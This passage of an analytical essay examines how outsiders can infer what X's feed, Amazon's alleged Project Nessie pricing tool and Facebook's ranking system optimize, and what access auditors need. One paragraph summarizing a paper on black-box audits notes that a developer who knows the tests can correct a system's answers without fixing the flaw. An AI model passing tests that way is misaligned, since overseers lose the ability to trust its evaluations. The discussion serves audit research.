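On January 20, 2026, X published rewritten code in a second repository, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine. PPC Land (2026) quotes Musk's promise to repeat the release every four weeks. A model based on Grok now made the predictions, and heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that X had removed the features its engineers had defined by hand. The code included the formula for the score but not the weights, so a reader could see that a predicted block lowers a post's score and a predicted reply raises it, but not by how much.

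X said it left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). John Thickstun of Cornell University called the release "redacted" and said it gave only a pretense of transparency. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because biased data could produce a biased model regardless of the code.

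These were fair criticisms of the January release, but one of Lazzaroni's comparisons is mistaken. He said the 2023 version scored posts by actual numbers of likes and replies, but its heavy ranker already used predictions.

Wiedemann went further, arguing that Musk no longer needs programmers to write his political preferences into the code, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The feed experiments make this plausible, but nobody could verify it from a release that left out the trained model.

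### The weights of August 2026

On August 13, 2026, X published a much larger version of its newer code, which included the weights. The complaint that they were missing therefore applies only to the releases before that date. (The older repository has a separate history. Social Media Today wrote that X never updated the 2023 code, but Bekavac and Mayer document updates in July 2023 and September 2025.)

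*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, reports that the model makes about 60 predictions for each post. The weights include:

| Predicted action | Weight | Weight relative to a like |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reply | 5 | 10 |
| Reply to an original post by someone who follows you back | 20 | 40 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 40 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

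As the blogger explains, each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take an action. Many users therefore misread the last row when they concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are extremely rare, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the viewer will report a post subtracts about 0.023 from its score, nearly as much as a 5% chance of a like adds. According to the code, the weights partly compensate for how rare an action is, so they don't show that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

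Other details in the code would be hard to work out from a feed. The extra weight for replies between people who follow each other has the same effect as a higher predicted chance of a reply, so an outsider who saw friends' posts near the top couldn't tell which was responsible. The system can also move posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear only next to suitable content. An auditor inferring the weights from the order of posts would mistake these moves for part of the ranking.

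For three minutes after a feed loads, the code allows a refresh to reuse the same scored posts. An auditor who refreshed an account every minute to measure how much its feed varies by chance would therefore underestimate that variation.

Five days after the release, Bonk (2026) reported on another outside study of the feed in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. The score the blogger describes adds up predicted actions and viewing time, and has no term for anger or party. If both accounts are right, the effect must come from what the model has learned about people's reactions, or from some part of the system outside the score.

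The weights changed after August. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. Mick also found a new rule that may cancel the points for predicted replies when Grok labels a post as fishing for them, but the switch that would turn it on isn't public. These findings come from one user's reading, but they suggest that an auditor who pooled four months of data would be estimating a mixture of several objectives.

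Outsiders also have to trust that the public code is the code X runs. In July 2026 Musk promised to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

### Amazon's Project Nessie

The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining a monopoly. Passages of the complaint made public that November describe a pricing algorithm code-named Project Nessie. *Amazon collected $1 billion in extra profits* (Hadero, 2023) summarizes the allegations. Nessie predicted where other online shops would follow a price increase, and Amazon raised its prices there. When the other shops followed, Amazon kept the higher price. The regulators say this brought in more than $1 billion in excess profit.

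They also allege that Amazon introduced Nessie in 2014 and switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. According to the complaint, the company paused it during outside scrutiny and restarted it "when it thinks that no one is watching".

Amazon says the regulators grossly mischaracterize Nessie. Its spokesman said the tool was meant to keep price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low, and that Amazon scrapped it years ago because it didn't work as intended. The court let most of the case proceed in 2024 and later scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the regulators' account of Nessie is still an allegation.

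#### What a price tracker could have seen

Suppose Amazon and another shop both sell a kettle for $10. Amazon raises its price to $12, the other shop follows two days later, and both prices stay there. Anyone who recorded both prices every hour could see which shop raised its price first, how quickly the other followed and how long the increase lasted. By recording prices for thousands of products, they could calculate how often Amazon's increases succeeded.

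Such data could also help test Amazon's explanation. If Nessie only stopped price matching from going too far, most of its increases should have returned unusually low prices to about the product's normal level. Increases from a normal price to a new high would fit the regulators' account better.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson's 2016 study of Amazon sellers could not have found this pattern, because it compared prices within Amazon's marketplace and Nessie allegedly depended on other shops following Amazon's increases. A tracker that also covered other shops would still have had trouble telling Nessie's increases from ordinary ones, because those shops would also appear to follow Amazon if it was the first to pass on a higher wholesale price.

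A price tracker could not have produced the $1 billion figure, which requires sales, costs and an estimate of what Amazon would have charged without Nessie. It might have shown that Amazon stopped leading prices upwards for a few weeks, but not why, and a pause during a sales season would have looked like ordinary discounting. If the allegation about scrutiny is true, an auditor who began collecting prices because of news coverage would have been especially likely to collect them while Nessie was off.

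Internal records may also have gaps. The complaint alleges that Amazon executives destroyed more than two years of messages by using the disappearing-message feature of the app Signal. Amazon calls the allegation baseless and says it told the FTC about its employees' use of Signal.

According to *Amazon designed its algorithm at Jeff Bezos's urging* (Ivanova, 2023), the FTC alleges in the same complaint that Bezos told executives to accept more "defects" in search results, the company's word for irrelevant or barely relevant ads, because advertising earned more than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. An outside audit could have counted the irrelevant ads, but it could not have shown whether Amazon had failed to notice the problem or had decided it was worth the money. Amazon says the FTC took the material out of context.

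### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and said that this would be good for people's well-being. Documents later leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee, showed how the company measured these interactions. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report in the Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a "significant" comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the two people were connected. The documents also showed that Facebook made the change partly because users had been commenting and posting less, which the announcement had not mentioned.

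Some outsiders had noticed the effect. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, could see which of BuzzFeed's posts spread, and in 2018 he wrote to Facebook that the new ranking was rewarding divisive content. He was right, but he couldn't have worked out how many points the ranking gave each kind of response, because divisive posts attract angry emoji, comments and reshares together.

Facebook could change one weight without changing the others. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that the company lowered the weight of the angry emoji in several steps, from five times that of a like in 2017 to zero in September 2020. Its researchers had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. After the last change, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active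 on Facebook as before.

So by then the weight on anger was apparently doing little to increase activity. Someone who had read the code in 2017 might reasonably have concluded that Facebook profited from anger, when it may only have chosen a poor measure of engagement. But the documents also contain evidence of how the company ranked its goals, including a decision that no audit of a feed could have revealed. Hagey and Horwitz report that in 2020 Mark Zuckerberg resisted extending a change that reduced the spread of harmful posts if it would substantially reduce meaningful social interactions.

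The leaked point values don't show how much comments and the angry emoji each contributed to the spread of divisive posts. Comments kept a high value after the angry emoji lost its value. The documents also don't include the predictions for individual users, which an outsider would need to calculate a post's score.

### Comparing the three cases

| | What outsiders found or could have found | What they missed | What the code or records leave open |
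|---|---|---|---|
| X | The feed favors engagement | Relative weights, penalties and a boost for paying users | What the model has learned, and whether X runs the public code |
| Amazon | Price increases that other shops followed | The alleged predictions, profit and reason for the pauses | Whether Nessie was meant to raise prices or to stop them from collapsing |
| Facebook | Divisive posts spread further after 2018 | The points, and how managers weighed them against harm | How much each weight contributed |

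How far an outsider can trust these records depends partly on who selected them. X decided which code to publish. The regulators who quoted Amazon's documents wanted to win a case, and Haugen wanted Facebook to change. A selection can mislead even if every line in it is authentic, but the regulators and Haugen also had reasons to look for evidence that the companies would not have volunteered.

Code and documents also provide different information. X's weights give the size of a reward to several decimal places but not its purpose. The executives' reported decisions at Amazon and Facebook and the emails between Costco and Instacart concern purpose, but they rarely specify the calculation that engineers then wrote. Either kind of evidence can go out of date quickly. Facebook's points from 2018 no longer described its feed in late 2020, and X changed several of its August weights within four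 months.

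## Which kinds of further access would settle what behavior leaves open?

Each kind of company record resolves a different ambiguity, so an auditor who can request more than a system's output has to choose which records to request. An invoice, for example, shows a shop's costs but not its demand forecast.

### An article missing from a feed

Suppose a feed shows a user a friend's question first and a comedy clip second, and leaves out an article from a newspaper that the user follows. A log of the posts considered, with the system's predictions and final scores, shows what happened to the article:

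| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Final score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's question | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.190 | First |
| Comedy clip | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.125 | Second |
| Newspaper article | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.112 | Not shown |

The system did consider the article and ranked it below the clip. If the score is a weighted sum and no other rule affected the question or the clip, their entries give two equations for the weights of a like ($a$) and a reply ($b$):

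$$0.04a + 0.03b = 0.190, \qquad 0.10a + 0.005b = 0.125.$$

The solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 5$. With these weights, the article should have scored 0.160 and ranked second. Its logged score is 70% of that, so some rule must have reduced it.

The log doesn't show whether the rule applies to links to other sites, to all news, or only to this newspaper. More logged posts would help distinguish these possibilities, except where two traits always occur together. The system's settings, meaning its weights, thresholds and switches, would settle the matter. They might, for example, include a rule that multiplies the score of any post with an outside link by 0.7.

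Settings don't show how a learned model uses inputs such as the paid checkmark on X, so the auditor needs to run the model to find out.

Logs and settings also don't show whether the predictions are right. An auditor allowed to run a randomized test on the live system could show the article to some users whose feeds would have left it out. If 4% of them replied instead of the predicted 2%, the article's score should have been 0.182 even after the link penalty, and the feed would be failing to maximize its own score.

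The purpose of the link rule is still unclear. It might keep people on the app, where they see advertisements, or it might be a crude defense against spam. Records of past experiments can help distinguish these purposes. Suppose the company tested the rule on a small group of users and found that viewing time rose by 1%, satisfaction in a survey fell by 0.5%, and spam stayed the same. Suppose it then adopted the rule but rejected another change that would have added only 0.2% to viewing time for the same loss of satisfaction. If managers weighed only viewing time and satisfaction, they treated a 1% loss of satisfaction as equivalent to losing between 0.4% and 2% of viewing time.

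This again uses revealed preference, but applies it to the managers instead of the system. The managers may have rejected the second change because it was expensive to run. Design documents and testimony could show whether that was the reason, and whether they adopted the link rule in the mistaken hope of reducing spam. Witnesses can misremember or have reasons to mislead, so an auditor should compare their accounts with the experiment records.

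### A shop that charges $14

Now suppose that the kettle shop and its only rival both charge $14, and that the shop is choosing between $14 and $12. It sells 45 kettles a week at $14. It would sell 70 at $12 if the rival stayed at $14, and 58 if the rival followed. At least four explanations fit the price:

| Why the shop charges $14 | Unit cost | Software's forecast of sales at $12 if the rival stays at $14 | Price if the rival can't respond |
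|---|---|---|---|
| High cost | $9 | 70 | $14 |
| Mistaken forecast | $6 | 55 | $14 |
| Expects the rival to follow a cut | $6 | 70 | $12 |
| Maximizes both shops' profit | $6 | 70 | $14 |

If each unit costs the shop $9, it earns $225 a week at a price of $14 and $210 at $12, so the higher price is more profitable. An invoice that shows a unit cost of $6 rules this out, because the shop could then earn $420 at $12 but only $360 at $14.

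The software's demand estimates show whether it has detected this opportunity. If it forecasts only 55 sales at $12, it calculates a profit of $330 and keeps the higher price because the forecast is wrong. Records of past price tests could show why the forecast is too low. For example, the shop may have cut its price only in weeks when its rival did too.

If the forecast is right, the software may predict that the rival would follow a cut, which would leave the shop with $348, or it may maximize the two shops' combined profit. If the rival's costs are the same, the shops earn $720 together at $14, but $660 if this shop cuts its price and the rival's sales fall from 45 to 30. An auditor could test this by having the rival hold its price for a few weeks and entering that fact into the software. The software would then cut to $12 if it had predicted a response, but stay at $14 if it maximized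 combined profit. Software that learns by trial and error might take much longer to adjust, so a few weeks at $14 would not be conclusive.

Even a conclusive test would leave a range of objectives possible. If the software maximizes its own firm's profit plus some weight times the rival's, any weight above one half keeps the price at $14. The software's settings would show the exact weight, but the auditor would need contracts, emails or testimony to learn who chose it and why.

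### Code without its data and settings

Source code alone would have left most of these questions open. It might show that a feed multiplies predictions by weights, or that a shop picks the price with the highest forecast profit, without giving the weights, costs or forecasts. X's 2025 release is an extreme case, because every ranking weight in it was zero.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain why access to the training data or a description of the training doesn't fully solve the problem. A model depends on its design, its training data and its training method, so neither the data nor the method alone determines which model results. For example, two companies could run identical ranking code and still promote different posts because one trained its model on chats between friends and the other on arguments between strangers. Only the finished model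 gives direct evidence of how the deployed system behaves.

When a language model labels the posts, an auditor may not be able to reconstruct a past ranking from the finished model alone. X's system stores one set of labels for each post, and Bekavac and Mayer point out that running the same model again may produce different ones. The auditor therefore also needs the stored labels.

The auditor must also confirm that the company really uses the system they are examining. A company might in good faith supply last month's version, or one that serves a small experimental group. To check, the auditor can record decisions from outside, using volunteers or test accounts, and then ask the company to reproduce them by running the examined copy on the inputs stored at the time. If 300 randomly chosen decisions all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the copy reproduces at least 99% of decisions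 of that kind. The company must not know in advance which decisions the auditor will choose. The auditor also has to repeat the check after updates, so Bekavac and Mayer recommend that companies date and number their releases in step with the live system.

### How much access is enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) examines what auditors can learn if they can only choose inputs and observe outputs. These auditors can find failures but can't show that none exist, because nobody can try every input. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

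The paper recommends two further kinds of access. White-box access covers a model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, code, training data, deployment details and the company's own evaluations. Most outside audits of feeds don't even have full black-box access, because the auditor can't set the system's data about other users or choose which posts compete for a place in the feed.

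Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum an auditor should get. It gives evidence about the actual system, costs relatively little, and lets auditors keep running the same test after the company redesigns its model. They accept that it can't reveal developers' intentions, which often matter in US law, but they think auditors often don't need access to the whole development process.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and the most useful kind of access depends on the question. To infer the objective of a feed or a pricing system, predictions, settings and documents would usually help more than the millions of numbers inside a neural network. White-box methods become more useful where a learned model has replaced written rules, as with X's labels for spam. An auditor could look for signs that the model internally distinguishes left-wing posts from right-wing ones,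 though Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such interpretation methods are still imperfect.

Companies object, with reason, that such access would expose trade secrets, personal data and security weaknesses. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Logs of a feed contain people's reading histories. Anyone who knew the exact thresholds of a spam filter could write posts that stay just below them. Publishing a shop's pricing rule might help rivals coordinate with it, since they could predict how it would respond to a price rise.

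But these are mostly objections to publication, and Casper and colleagues describe several ways an auditor can work under confidentiality. Auditors can run their analyses on the company's servers without copying the model, or write their tests on a mock version and have the company run them on the real one. They can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules can penalize leaks, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

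When access is confidential, no one else can repeat the analysis. If the company runs the secure room, the auditor also depends on the company to supply the right system and complete logs.

### Testing compliance without finding the objective

A regulator can enforce some rules without knowing what a system optimizes. The limits on who sees Meta's housing ads, the regret test for sellers, and New York City's Local Law 144 all concern results. The New York law, which Cen and Alur use as a case study, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare how the tools treat applicants of different sexes and races, and to publish a summary.

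Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, propose a comparable rule for feeds. Each user has a baseline feed that reflects their own choices, such as the latest posts from the accounts they follow. The platform may rank posts as it likes if its feed stays close to that baseline. The information in the two feeds must be similar enough that the user would make similar decisions after reading either one, even if the posts differ.

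Suppose a town is voting on a new tram line, and a user's baseline feed contains good arguments on both sides. A ranked feed with different posts but a similar balance should pass, while one with only arguments against the tram would probably fail.

The audit needs black-box access to the ranking algorithm but no private information about users. Cen and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a platform can comply and remain profitable, and has no incentive to create echo chambers.

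Passing would reveal little about the objective, since a feed that maximizes clicks and one that maximizes viewing time could both stay close to the baseline. The baseline is also not fully independent of the algorithm, which influences whom people follow, as the experiment on X's feeds showed. A user who follows conspiracy theorists will get a baseline full of conspiracy theories, a limitation that Cen and colleagues accept.

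### Data access under European law

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance, but they don't have to give numerical weights. Under Article 40(3), the largest platforms must also explain the design and logic of their recommenders to regulators on request. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of the largest services in August 2026. Breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

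Article 40(4) lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They may request only data they need to study "systemic risks", such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health, or to assess how platforms address them. A researcher who wants to know what a feed maximizes would have to connect the question to one of these risks.

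The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides within 80 working days, though it can extend the deadline. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers will get access, for example in a secure environment. The platform can ask for changes, but the European Commission says commercial considerations are not an automatic ground for refusal. Article 40(4) neither mentions nor excludes source code.

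These rules cover only the largest platforms and search engines. They might help a researcher study prices on a big marketplace, since consumer protection is one of the fundamental rights, but they don't apply to an independent kettle shop or a supplier of rental software.

The system started slowly. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe a request to TikTok that they submitted on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. To study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, they asked for reported content, internal moderation guidelines, and posts that TikTok's research tool didn't reliably provide. They applied through the Dutch regulator, but its assessment was not binding, and Ireland's regulator rejected the request in February 2026 because it failed five of seven criteria. The applicants had not proved that they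 worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's official languages.

Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, and conclude that an application is more like a legal proceeding than a grant proposal. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19 and were assessing them. At about that time, the law firm Matheson was still expecting the Irish regulator's first reasoned request.

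Enforcement has so far concerned public data, which Article 40(12) separately opens to researchers who meet less demanding conditions. The Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress in June 2025. It preliminarily found TikTok and Meta in breach that October, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access.

Meta's later commitments don't resolve that finding. They cover how users report illegal content and complain about moderation, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (November 30, 2026). The Commission also closed two parts of its investigation of Meta, but The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) does not identify them.

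EU data protection law also gives individuals a right to their own data, and Uber drivers used that data to compare fares with their pay. *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing* (Li, 2025) warns that a company may avoid this law by basing prices on a group's traits without identifying anyone in it.

### Price notices, subpoenas and scraping

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025. A seller that uses a customer's personal data to set an individual price must generally display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The notice separates personalized prices from other prices, which comparing prices offered at the same time often can't do. For example, a shop that assigned its prices purely by chance would presumably not have to show the notice. The notice doesn't reveal which data mattered, whether they raised or lowered the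 price, or what the algorithm maximizes.

Government investigators have the most direct routes to costs, experiment records and evidence of purpose. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions for a study, as it did with its October 2026 orders on pricing. It can also demand documents and testimony when it suspects a violation, and state attorneys general have similar powers. But federal law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets, so the public may learn only general findings unless a case goes to court.

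Researchers without such powers often depend on scraping and test accounts, which many platforms prohibit in their terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who planned to test job sites with fake profiles, a US federal court ruled that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the main computer-hacking law. A company can still sue for breach of contract, as LinkedIn did against the data company hiQ. In 2022, a court held that hiQ's scraping and fake accounts had violated LinkedIn's user agreement.

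The EU gives qualifying researchers more protection. One of the European Commission's objections to X was that the platform's terms barred these researchers from collecting public data themselves, including by scraping.
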